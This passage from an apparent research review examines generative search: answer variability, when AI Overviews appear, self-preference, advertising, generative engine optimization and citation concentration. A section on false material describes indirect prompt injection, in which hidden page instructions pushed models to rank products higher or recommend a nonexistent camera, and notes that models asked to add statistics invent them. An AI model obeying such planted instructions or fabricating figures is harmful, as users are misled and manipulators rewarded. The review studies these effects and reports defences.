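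The researchers also made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. For this test they used rank-biased overlap, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to the top of the list. Compared with repeating an identical query, editing it lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary results. Gemini's score fell only from 0.52 to 0.50, but its sources already varied so much between identical queries that the edits could add little variation.

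Changing the meaning of a question can have a larger effect on the answer. Google warns that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" Ordinary search results are also sensitive to how a question is framed.

Different sources do not always produce a different answer. Kirsten and colleagues found that the topics in the answers stayed fairly stable over two months even though the pages changed. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, found that repeated queries often retrieved different sources but produced similarly worded answers. Such changes in sources matter more to the publishers who gain or lose a link than to the reader.

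Sometimes, though, the conclusion changes when the same question is asked again. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that allowed a positive, negative or mixed answer, then repeated them five minutes later. Depending on the system, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed category, though some of these only moved to or from "mixed". An AI Overview first gave the correct answer that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, but five minutes later it gave the opposite answer.

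Recommendation lists also vary. In July 2026, *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for Germany and the United States. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. Answers to objective questions were more consistent than answers to subjective ones, but topic and wording explained only about a fifth of the differences in consistency between questions.

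This variation comes partly from how language models choose words. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely token. But *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the index, the retrieval system and outside services can still change. A small early difference can also spread, since one changed word in a rewritten search may bring back different pages, which then lead to different text.

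Retrieval can't fully explain the differences either. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that ChatGPT's lists still differed when it used the same search query and cited the same sites. They could not separate the remaining causes, which include the model's choice of words and experiments that companies run on their own services.

The sources a search engine typically cites also change over longer periods. Chen and Koudas measured how much of the variation in citations between pages on the same website carried over from one two-week period to another. For ChatGPT, 40% carried over after two weeks and 14% after ten, compared with 47% and 29% for Gemini.

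Yet the totals are fairly consistent. Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations separately for the odd and even days of the 90-day period, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.82. Any one answer may still leave out a page that the system cites often.

A publisher who checks one AI Overview and finds no link has learned little. Earlier research recommended repeating a query seven or eight times. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight repetitions were almost always enough to identify the most frequent first item when it had a clear lead, but worked only about half the time when two items were close. In their audit, Kirsten and colleagues used one answer per query for most of their comparisons, which is reasonable for an average over thousands of queries but weak evidence about any single query.

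## Who decides when an answer appears and what it draws on?

Google decides whether a search produces an AI Overview and which pages it draws on. Other people have some influence. Searchers choose the wording of their queries, advertisers pay to appear nearby, and publishers can rewrite their pages to suit the model. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from audits.

### Three audits of Google

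For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent Google the same 11,372 English queries in 2024 and 2025. Most came from public collections of real Google and Bing searches and from the question forum Quora, and about two-thirds were questions. The first round, in October and November 2024, covered the seven countries that then had AI Overviews. The researchers repeated the searches there in August and September 2025 and added 236 other countries and territories that autumn. They used SerpApi, a commercial service that automates Google searches, and set a location for each search. Because the queries stayed the same, changes in the results had to come from Google or the web rather than from people's search habits.

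Grossman and colleagues ran their 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025, using SerpApi to simulate a phone in Newark, New Jersey. Of these, 5,000 came from a sample of real searches. The others let the researchers compare types of query, such as shopping keywords, debate questions and requests for explanations from Reddit. They also tested separate sets of queries about politicians and trending topics. For 100 queries, they compared SerpApi's results with those from a signed-in browser, and the two agreed about as well as two SerpApi runs did.

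For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a program that each day collected queries from Google Trends, a public list of rising searches, and typed them into a browser with no search history. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, it ran 55,393 queries from Virginia, about half of them on sport.

### Why estimates run from 14% to 67%

The activation rate is the share of sampled queries for which a generated answer appears. The table gives rates from the three audits and from Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, which recorded people's own searches.

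| Study | Queries | Date | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Participants' own searches | Early 2026 | 42% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Sample of real queries | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | All 11,500 queries | December 2025 | 65.6% |
| Aral and colleagues | Mostly questions, United States | August–September 2025 | 67% |

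The most recent rate is also the lowest, but the samples contain very different numbers of questions, so this does not mean that Google was withdrawing the feature. In the trending sample, only 7.6% of queries began with a question word such as "how" or "is". Google showed an overview for 64.7% of those and for 9.5% of the rest.

If two-thirds of the trending queries had been questions, as in the sample that Aral and colleagues used, and the rates for questions and other queries had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 46%. Phrasing would therefore account for roughly 32 of the 53 percentage points between the lowest and highest rates in the table. This is only a rough estimate because the two teams identified questions differently.

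News explains some of the remaining gap. Google says it limits overviews on rapidly evolving topics and shows them where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 8.1% of trending queries. The rate was 4.8% for topics that had started trending in the past five days and 12.7% for older ones.

Trending searches also tend to be short. Two-word queries made up 41% of Xu and colleagues' sample. Only 3.4% of these queries produced an overview, compared with 58.1% of queries with six or more words.

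The wording of a query affects whether an overview appears, even when the subject stays the same. When Grossman and colleagues reduced 1,000 questions to keywords, the share that produced an overview fell from 86.2% to 76.5%. The difference was much larger for shopping queries. Keywords such as "star lamp projector galaxy" produced an overview 17.4% of the time, compared with 92% for questions such as "What is the best star lamp projector for a small room?" Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may see more generated answers because they are more likely to type full questions.

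The rates of 42% and 51.5% are probably the best guides to everyday use, since both come from real searches. They are also close to the estimates of 43% to 48% from late 2026. But the rate is likely to be much higher for a publisher whose readers mostly ask "how" questions, and lower for one that covers football results.

### Countries and topics that Google treats differently

AI Overviews spread from seven countries to 229 countries and territories between the first and last rounds of the audit by Aral and colleagues. In most of these places, 55% to 70% of the queries produced an overview. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none, although Google added France in July 2026. These gaps may have different causes. China blocks Google Search, for example, and American sanctions restrict business with Iran and Cuba.

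Overviews appeared for only 7.4% of queries in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia. All the queries were in English, so these rates don't show the results for searches in Icelandic or Somali. Still, by 2025 the country a search came from was a better predictor of whether an overview would appear than the topic or phrasing of the query. Two people in different countries could type the same words on the same day and get different kinds of results page.

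The share of queries that produced an overview changed most for Covid. In the seven original countries, it rose from about 1% in late 2024 to 66% the following summer. Only 74 queries were about Covid, but the margin of error for a sample that size is about 11 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the jump.

The rate rose much less for other topics, from 51% to about 72% for other health queries and from 5% to about 16% for shopping queries. Google most likely had a specific restriction on Covid answers in 2024 and had removed most or all of it by the next summer. The new Covid answers were also harder to check, because only half of them displayed references, compared with 92% of other overviews.

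Aral and colleagues attribute the change to American politics. The Biden administration had pressed online platforms to limit Covid misinformation. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump signed an executive order that condemned and ended this policy. Aral and colleagues write that exposure to AI answers about Covid then rose "almost overnight".

The change fits the timing of the order, but the audit cannot show that it was sudden or that the order caused it. The two rounds of searches were more than nine months apart, and Google could have changed its policy at any point between them. It may have trusted a newer model more, or decided that medical advice on Covid had become stable enough to summarise. The order was addressed to federal agencies and did not require Google to do anything.

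The change also reached well beyond the United States. The same queries were run in all seven countries, so the average could reach 66% only if the rate rose in at least five of them. Google may apply one rule everywhere and set it with Washington in mind, but a general decision about quality would produce the same pattern. Weekly searches from early 2025 and Google's internal records would help distinguish these explanations.

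Two studies that tested different kinds of political queries found very different rates of overviews. Xu and colleagues found overviews for 7.5% of trending political queries and described this as suppression. Grossman and colleagues asked "What is the politician [NAME] known for?" about every member of Congress and the runners-up in their last elections, and 93.8% of those queries produced an overview.

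The difference probably has more to do with the queries than with a change of policy. Asking what a politician is known for is a full question with a fairly stable answer, while a trending political query is usually a few words about recent news. The comparison with the 13.7% average also overstates the case for suppression, because sport (9.8%) and travel (8.7%) were below average too, and neither is generally considered a sensitive subject. To show that Google suppresses generated answers about politics in particular, researchers would need to compare political and non-political queries with similar wording, length and age.

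Google shows overviews for some controversial questions. Grossman and colleagues found that they were common for debate questions, such as whether countries should reform their immigration laws. A third of those overviews opened with a yes or a no.

### Do search companies favour their own sites?

Google owns YouTube, and Baidu runs an encyclopedia, a question-and-answer site and a publishing platform. Both companies can therefore send readers from a generated answer to their other services.

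Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to google.com and youtube.com for more queries than Google's ordinary results did. Most of the other large sites with big differences were linked less often in AI Overviews. Gemini also linked to YouTube more often than ordinary results did, but the difference was smaller.

Xu and colleagues' results complicate this. Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, with 5.5% of all citations. But eleven social and video platforms, including YouTube, together supplied only 14.2% of the citations in overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links elsewhere on the first page. The group figures do not show whether YouTube's own share was also lower in overviews.

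The two audits also compared overviews with different sets of links. Grossman and colleagues counted about nine ordinary results per page. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per page, which probably includes boxes of videos and social media posts. Overviews could easily link to YouTube more often than the ordinary results do but less often than the page as a whole. To test fairly for self-preference, researchers have to state which baseline they are using.

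For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) submitted 500 real English queries and their Chinese translations to both search engines. They ran the searches from Milan between 20 June and 10 July 2026. Google produced an overview for about 97% of queries in each language, while Baidu did so for 82% of the Chinese queries and 4% of the English ones.

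Baidu's encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer site were among the sources its Chinese overviews cited most. The researchers counted each web host, such as baike.baidu.com, once per overview. The most-cited host accounted for 27.1% of these counts on Baidu and 6.6% in Google's Chinese overviews.

The researchers also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every host appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few hosts account for nearly all appearances. It was 0.895 for Baidu in Chinese, 0.500 for Google in Chinese and 0.462 for Google in English. Because they counted Baidu's services as separate hosts, these figures understate how much of the total belonged to Baidu as a company.

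Baidu and Google also drew on largely different parts of the web for the same Chinese queries. Of the 3,183 hosts that appeared in either company's Chinese overviews, only 103 appeared in both. The answers themselves were more alike. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. For matched queries, the median similarity between any two of the three settings was between 0.70 and 0.81. This measures whether answers are about similar things, so two answers that disagree on a fact can still score highly.

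None of this shows that either company meant to favour itself. Baidu's encyclopedia may simply cover many of these subjects well, or Baidu may find its own pages easier to retrieve than those of rival Chinese services. Li and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions about how either system works internally. They also didn't compare Baidu's overviews with its ordinary results, so the preference could come from Baidu's search ranking in general.

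An audit can show that a company's own pages appear more often than some baseline. To show that they appear more often than they deserve, researchers also need to measure how useful the pages are, for example by asking people to rate them without seeing who owns them. Under Grimmelmann's adviser theory, the second comparison is the one that matters, because a search engine may recommend its own service if users would prefer it. Even if a search engine clearly favors worse pages, that could be an accident of the software. Evidence of intent would have to come from internal documents or testimony, which competition authorities can demand but researchers usually cannot.

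### Advertisements around the answer

Advertising gives Google another interest in when an overview appears. Xu and colleagues found sponsored results on 164 of the 7,583 pages with an overview, or 2.2%. On 39 of those pages, an advertisement appeared above the overview. No advertisements appeared inside an overview, although Google sells that position in the United States. These low figures mostly reflect the sample, since few companies pay to advertise beside searches for match results and breaking news.

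Google can answer a question and still earn money if the person then clicks on an advertisement on the same page.

In the shopping results, overviews were common for comparisons and advice but rare for product keywords, which advertisers value highly and people often type when they are close to buying. Google could be protecting its advertising income, but it could also have learned that people who type a product name want to see products and prices. Both explanations predict the same activation rates, so an audit cannot show which is right.

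### How publishers try to get into the answer

Soon after search engines appeared, publishers and companies began adjusting their pages to rank higher, a practice called search engine optimization. The equivalent for generated answers, generative engine optimization, means changing web content so that generative search is more likely to cite or repeat it.

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term and tested nine kinds of edit, including adding quotations, statistics or references, simplifying the language, using a more authoritative tone and repeating keywords from the query. For each query, the researchers took the text of Google's top five results, chose one page at random and had a language model rewrite it. They then gave all five pages to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote an answer with citations.

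Their main measure of a page's visibility gives more weight to sentences near the start of the answer:

V(c) = Σ [words in s × e^(−position of s / n)] / W

The sum covers every sentence s that cites page c, in an answer of n sentences and W words. In a ten-sentence answer, the last sentence counts about 41% as much as the first. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally.

The researchers then scaled the scores so that the five pages' shares added up to 100%. Before editing, the chosen page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and adding references to 24.6%. Repeating keywords, an old trick in search engine optimization, lowered it to 17.7%.

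The rise from 19.3% to 27.2%, an increase of about 41%, is the main basis for the well-known claim that optimization can raise visibility "by up to 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* points out that marketers often repeat the figure as a promise about ChatGPT. The model received the page every time, so the experiment did not test whether a search engine would find it, and it did not measure clicks. The researchers also tried the edits on Perplexity and found gains of up to 37% on a different measure, but they uploaded the pages as files.

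The five pages' shares in this test always add up to 100%, so a gain for one page means a loss among the others. With references, the share of the page in fifth place rose by 115%, while that of the page in first place fell by 30%. If every publisher makes the same edit, most of the advantage should disappear.

### Does optimization still work?

The edits that did best in 2023 seem to have stopped working. In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) added quotations, statistics or references to pages and tested the edited pages with ten newer models. To control for length, they compared each edited page with a version containing the same amount of neutral filler.

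Adding quotations changed a page's share by −0.33 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.84 to 0.17), compared with the gain of about 8 points expected from the 2023 results. Statistics changed it by −0.28 points and references by −0.79. Bajemon and Rochet work for a company in this field, but a finding that popular techniques do nothing does little to promote it. Like the original experiment, theirs gave each model five pages, so it did not test whether the edits help a page to be found.

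Edits can even make a page harder to find. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes SAGEO Arena, a test that included the search step and covered 171,003 documents. Rewriting a page's main text reduced its chance of reaching the top 20 search results by about 9% and its chance of being cited in the final answer by 6%. An edit that makes a page more quotable may remove words that helped the system retrieve it.

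More elaborate methods can still have large effects once a model has the page. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six web pages for each, describing products with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One page had the original description and reviews, and the other five had versions rewritten with different optimization methods. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok to read the six pages and rank the products.

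One method, CORE, repeatedly revises a text based on how a language model ranks it. The version it produced came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. If the text had made no difference, each version would have come first about 17% of the time.

There are several reasons not to expect the same success for a real product. The specifications were identical, so the chatbots had little except the wording to judge by. The researchers had used ChatGPT's own rankings to tune some of the CORE texts. They also gave the chatbots the page addresses, so the test again left out the search.

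The results also depended on the system and on the order of the pages. Any two of the three chatbots agreed on the best product for only 49% to 66% of brands. On ChatGPT, the CORE page won 93.8% of the time when the researchers listed it first and 73.8% when they listed it last. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, ranked the CORE version last on average.

A company that optimizes for one service may therefore gain little on another. Grossman and colleagues found that even AI Overviews and Gemini, both Google products, shared fewer sources with each other than either did with Google's ordinary results. Tannenbaum compared four services on 15 commercial questions and found that in 85% of the comparisons between two services, the two cited no page in common. For the three services with data on consecutive days, about two-thirds of the cited pages changed overnight.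 The questions were all about software for tracking visibility in AI search, an unusually crowded subject for optimization, so the figures may not apply to other subjects.

A small company's product is probably harder to find through a general question than by name. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites a study of 112 start-ups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name. When the researchers asked for a type of product without naming one, the start-ups' products appeared in only 3.3% of cases.

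Few studies have measured whether optimization brings visitors. In one case the survey describes, a website edited some of its pages, and its total visits from ChatGPT grew to 5.7 times their earlier level. But visits to the pages it had not edited also grew, to 3.5 times, over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT. After accounting for this growth, the researchers estimated that the edits had multiplied visits by 1.8. A check using a made-up start date for the edits did not rule out chance as the cause of this increase.

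The survey covers 45 studies and identifies no technique with a lasting effect on whether several services find a page. It recommends writing relevant pages that search engines can retrieve and readers can verify, which is largely the same as good advice for ordinary search.

### When the added material is false

Optimization can improve a page for readers, such as when a publisher adds a reliable source. But it can also reward fabrication. A model told to add numbers will often make them up if it has none to use. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, an automated checker compared the numbers in each rewritten description with the product's specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions rewritten by adding statistics, and only 6 of the other 320.

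*GEO-Flag* (2026), a study of how to detect optimized pages, warns that these techniques can make weak or false claims look well supported. This is a particular problem in a generated answer, because a reader may see the statistic and a link without opening the page to check where the number came from.

Some people go further and write text aimed at the model instead of the reader. In a technique called indirect prompt injection, a page might contain a hidden instruction to recommend a certain product. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* reports an experiment in which such text raised a product by about three places in rankings from a Perplexity model. In another experiment, Nestaas and colleagues used manipulated pages to raise the rate at which a commercial system recommended a nonexistent camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. These experiments show that real products had this weakness,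 but the researchers controlled the pages that the models read, and the companies have since changed their systems.

False material can also enter an answer when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" several hours before their boxing match. The AI Overview gave Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported this.

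Companies can defend against some of these attacks by comparing independent sources and by preventing models from following instructions in web pages. One method in the survey, which checks how retrieved documents relate to each other, cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80%. But stricter filters may also reject a small manufacturer's honest description of its own product, because it can look a lot like promotion. Readers would then see only what larger sites have written about the product.

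## Do generated answers use fewer or different sources?

The pages that generated answers draw on differ from the organic results for the same query. It is less clear whether the answers draw on fewer sites overall or favour large ones. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they count in different ways.

### How much do the lists overlap?

Suppose an AI Overview cites nine sites, the organic results link to nine, and three sites appear in both. Together the two lists contain 15 different sites, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/15, or 0.20. Lists with a low score can still overlap a fair amount, since each list here shares a third of its sites with the other.

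Jaccard similarity ignores order. Rank-biased overlap compares the lists' first places, then their top twos, then their top threes, and so on:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here A₃, for example, is the share of sites that the top three places of the two lists have in common. The constant p controls how quickly the weights fall, and Grossman and colleagues set it to 0.9. If the three shared sites take the first three places in both lists, in the same order, the score is 0.58. If they take the last three places, it is 0.16. Both scores assume that the lists would go on sharing a third of their sites after ninth place, a common assumption for short lists. The Jaccard similarity is 0.20 in both cases.

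Grossman and colleagues compared the sources in AI Overviews and organic results for 7,439 queries. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.18, and the average rank-biased overlap was 0.23. Each list had about nine pages, so a typical pair shared roughly three. Jaccard similarity was highest for debate questions, at 0.24, and lowest for product keywords, at 0.08. Random variation explains only a small part of the difference between the lists, because two overviews generated for the same query at the same moment have far more similar sources.

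These scores compare individual pages, so two different Wikipedia articles count as a disagreement. Kirsten and colleagues also compared domains, such as wikipedia.org. On average, 53% of the domains in an AI Overview were missing from the top ten organic results, and 27% were missing from the top hundred. Hardly anyone looks that far down the results, so an overview can show people sites they would almost never have found with the same query.

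Query fan-out is the most likely reason. A page that ranks well for "ways to remove weeds without chemicals" may rank poorly for a general question about lawns. To test this, researchers would need to compare an overview with the organic results for each extra search, but Google does not publish those searches.

Low overlap is not unusual in search, though. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google's organic results with Bing's for 100 queries and found a rank-biased overlap of only 0.14. By this measure, switching from Google to Bing would change a person's sources more than reading the AI Overview instead of Google's links. But few people use Bing, while Google shows overviews to billions.

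The comparison with Bing also shows the limits of overlap as a measure. Two lists can share no pages and still be equally varied, so a low score shows that the sources differ but not whether one list is more diverse.

### Different pages from familiar sites

Across many queries, AI Overviews and organic results draw on many of the same sites. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took 11,000 real Google searches, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, and ran them on Google from a location in Illinois. They also sent the searches to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and to Perplexity's search service combined with a Grok model.

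The researchers listed the 100 domains each system used most. The lists for AI Overviews and Google's organic results overlapped by 68%. The researchers describe their measure as Jaccard similarity, which would mean the two lists shared about 81 domains. If they meant a simple percentage, the lists shared 68. GPT-4o-mini's list overlapped with each of the Google lists by only about 25%.

Two systems can cite different sites for every query and still use the same sites overall. For example, the organic results for one query might link to Wikipedia and Reddit while the overview cites YouTube and Quora, and for another query the two pairs might be swapped. The overlap is zero for each query, but both systems have used the same four sites.

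The two measures also count different things. Overlap between pages is usually lower than overlap between domains, and a list of the top hundred domains leaves out thousands of rarely used sites, where systems can differ more. The list also doesn't show how often a system uses each site. Reddit was among the most prominent domains in both of Google's lists, but it appeared in the organic results for 42% of queries and in overviews for 7%. Part of that gap is probably because only 57.8% of the queries produced an overview.

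A large publisher may make up for losses on some queries with gains on others, but a small site that covers one subject has few other queries where it could do so.

Huang and colleagues also sorted the domains by type:

| Type of site | GPT-4o-mini with search | Perplexity with Grok | AI Overviews | Organic results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference | 27.3 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 11.0 |
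| News | 7.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Government and institutions | 7.0 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Social media and forums | 0.1 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| Video | 6.9 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

*Share of cited domains (%). The remaining domains were of other types.*

AI Overviews resemble Google's organic results more than they resemble the other two generative systems. The company that runs the system may therefore affect the mix of sources more than whether it gives an answer or a list of links.

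A citation also doesn't show how much of an answer comes from the cited page. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia scored 5.4 percentage points above the average for the sources in the same answer, while pages from social media and forums scored 22.1 points below it, so an overview that cites Reddit may contain little of what people wrote there.

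However, the scoring method favoured long pages because it used only the best-matching passage from each page. When the researchers used the average passage instead, the disadvantage for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. The same bias could explain some of the result for forums.

### Do generated answers favour large websites?

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular sites more often than organic results did, and to less popular sites less often. They warn that small publishers could lose visitors and that fewer companies might end up producing most information.

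Two audits found the opposite: generated answers took a smaller share of their sources from the top 1,000 sites than organic results did. In Grossman and colleagues' audit, those sites supplied 37.8% of organic results, 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9% of those in Gemini's answers. In Kirsten and colleagues' audit, they supplied 38% of organic results and 34% of overview sources. Sites outside the top million supplied 11% of organic results and 15% of overview sources.

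These differences are small, but larger at the top of the list, where people look most. Grossman and colleagues found that the first organic result came from a top-1,000 site for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested six generative services with 55,936 queries and also found that they tended to cite less popular domains than Google and Bing returned.

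The three audits of AI Overviews differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Aral and colleagues | Grossman and colleagues | Kirsten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity ranking | Cisco Umbrella | Tranco | Tranco |
| Places | 243 countries and territories | Mainly Newark, New Jersey | United States, with a check in Germany |
| Dates | Autumn 2024 and August–November 2025 | December 2025 | Mainly September 2025 |
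| Little-visited sites in overviews | Fewer | More | More |

Cisco ranks domains by how often devices look up their internet addresses, which software often does in the background. Tranco combines several popularity rankings for use in research. The Cisco list was missing 21.2% of the domains in the organic results, while Tranco was missing 11% in the audit by Kirsten and colleagues. The two lists therefore differ considerably in which sites count as "little-visited."

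But the choice of list cannot fully explain the disagreement. In their paper's supplement, Aral and colleagues report that the Cisco list was missing 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews and 21.2% of those in organic results. The difference in this simple total is in the opposite direction from their main finding, even though both use the same list and searches.

The main finding is based on the share of little-visited sites for each query in each country, averaged across all of them. Pooling the links instead can reverse the result. For example, one overview might have 2 links, neither to a little-visited site, and another might have 18 links, 9 of them to little-visited sites. The pooled share is 9 of 20, or 45%, but the average of the two overviews' shares is only 25%. If every organic list has ten links and three go to little-visited sites, the organic share is 30% by both methods. The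 overviews' share is then higher than the organic share if the links are pooled and lower if the shares are averaged.

The number of links in an overview varies a lot, and overviews with very few links tend to answer short factual questions, which a well-known reference site can often answer alone. The main finding also covers only searches that had both an overview and organic results, while the simple total for organic results may include searches without an overview, many of which were for a particular well-known site. Either the variation in link counts or the difference in which searches were included could have caused the reversal.

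Averaging does not explain everything, though. Grossman and colleagues count each query once when they compare first sources, so overviews with many links get no extra weight.

Location is another possible explanation. Searches from the United States make up very little of the average that Aral and colleagues calculated. In other countries, organic results for an English query might include local sites with little worldwide traffic, while overviews rely on large international ones. This is a guess, and the only evidence is weak. Kirsten and colleagues found only minor differences between American and German searches.

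Differences in dates and queries are less likely explanations. Kirsten and colleagues ran their searches in the same season as much of the worldwide audit, and all three teams drew on public collections of real searches, including some of the same ones.

For American searches, the better evidence indicates that AI Overviews use slightly more little-visited sites than organic results do. Whether this is true worldwide is still unknown. Researchers could largely settle the question by reanalysing the data from Aral and colleagues one country at a time, using both popularity lists and both ways of averaging.

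A site's popularity is a rough measure of how prominent its writers are. A stranger's post on Reddit, for example, counts as coming from one of the world's largest sites. *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat, 2026) examines people who post about 44 blockchain companies on X. For each company, it compares the ten highest-ranked people on a public leaderboard with those in the bottom half. On average, each person in the top ten received a share of the citations that was 4.3 percentage points larger on Grok and 4.8 points larger on Perplexity. At least on this subject, generative search favoured people who were already prominent, which a ranking of websites could not have shown.

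### Do a few sites get most of the citations?

A service could cite many little-known sites once each and still give most of its citations to a few favourites. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the totals are:

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

The sum adds the differences in citations between every pair of sites, counting each pair twice. U is the number of sites and x̄ is the average number of citations per site. If four sites have 1, 1, 1 and 9 citations, the sum is 48 and the Gini coefficient is 48/96, or 0.50. The effective number of sources, calculated here from shares of citations instead of attention, is 1.7, which means the citations are slightly more concentrated than if two sites had shared them equally.

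The two measures can disagree about whether a service has become more diverse. Suppose a service cites ten sites ten times each, then adds 30 new sites and cites each of them once:

| | Ten sites | Ten sites plus 30 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations for the original ten | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.52 |
| Effective number of sources | 10 | 16.4 |

The service now cites more sites, and its most-cited sites receive a smaller share of the citations, but the Gini coefficient has risen because the newly cited sites have so few citations each. A high Gini coefficient can therefore reflect a long list of rarely cited sites.

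*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed about 24,000 conversations from a website where people compared answers from two AI search models. The conversations took place between March and May 2025 and involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% of the 366,087 citations were to news sites.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sites cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
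| Share of news citations for the top 20 | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Perplexity had a higher Gini coefficient than Google even though its top 20 sites received a smaller share. Yang attributes this to the many sites that Perplexity cited only once or twice.

The news citations from OpenAI's models were highly concentrated, with 22.8% going to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. The shares that Yang lists imply an effective number of about 12 news sources for OpenAI, compared with at least 80 for Google and at least 90 for Perplexity. Since many newspapers republish news agency reports, some of OpenAI's citations may point to the original version of a story.

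Left-leaning sites received between 14.5% and 26.3% of each company's news citations, and right-leaning sites received no more than 1.2%. Most of the rest went to sites that Yang classified as centrist. The classification reflects the politics of the Twitter users who shared each site.

Yang did not collect organic search results for the same questions, so the study cannot show whether generated answers made news citations more concentrated or more left-leaning. Trielli and Diakopoulos had already found both patterns in Google's Top Stories box in 2017.

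The study also offers some evidence that competition might not correct such patterns. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, people's preferences had no statistically significant association with the political leaning or quality of the news sources. If users don't react to the choice of sources, companies have little commercial reason to vary them.

Other studies rank the same companies differently. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) covers commercial queries from January to March 2026.

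| Gini coefficient | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| *Don't Measure Once* | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Allaham and Diakopoulos found a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for the four services combined, higher than for any one of them. When the services are combined, sites that all four cite often accumulate citations from each, while a site that only one service cites gains none from the others. Gini coefficients therefore depend on how much data researchers combine, so comparing them between studies is risky.

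The same data can also make the services' choice of sources look broad or narrow. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, so more than three-quarters went to other sites. But 59.1% of the domains appeared only once.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same queries on generative services and ordinary search engines to compare how concentrated their sources were. All six generative services had a lower Gini coefficient than Google and Bing, meaning their citations were spread more evenly. The differences were slight, and were clearest for Gemini and Grok, which often cited nothing. When a service cites fewer sources overall, popular sources have less opportunity to accumulate many more citations than others, so the lower coefficients may not reflect a deliberate effort to spread citations more evenly.

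The same study gives the clearest evidence of fewer sources per answer. Generated answers linked to an average of 4.3 pages on 3.4 domains, compared with 10.3 pages on 7.3 domains for ordinary search. But 37% of all the domains in the study appeared only in generated answers. The study compared six answer services with two search engines, so the answer services had more chances to find a rare site, which would have raised this percentage.

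*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that the most cited domain supplied less than 30% of the citations for 95.3% of queries. It supplied at least half for only 0.8% of queries, often questions with one official source, such as how to apply for public housing in Zhengzhou. These figures measure concentration within each answer, and a service with varied sources in each answer can still use several of the same sites in most of them.

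Concentration also varies greatly between services. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put the same questions to ten Chinese and Western services. Each service's top 20 domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. The average Jaccard similarity between two services' top 20 was 0.20, equivalent to six or seven shared domains. People who use several services may therefore see a wider range of sources than the figures for any one service suggest.

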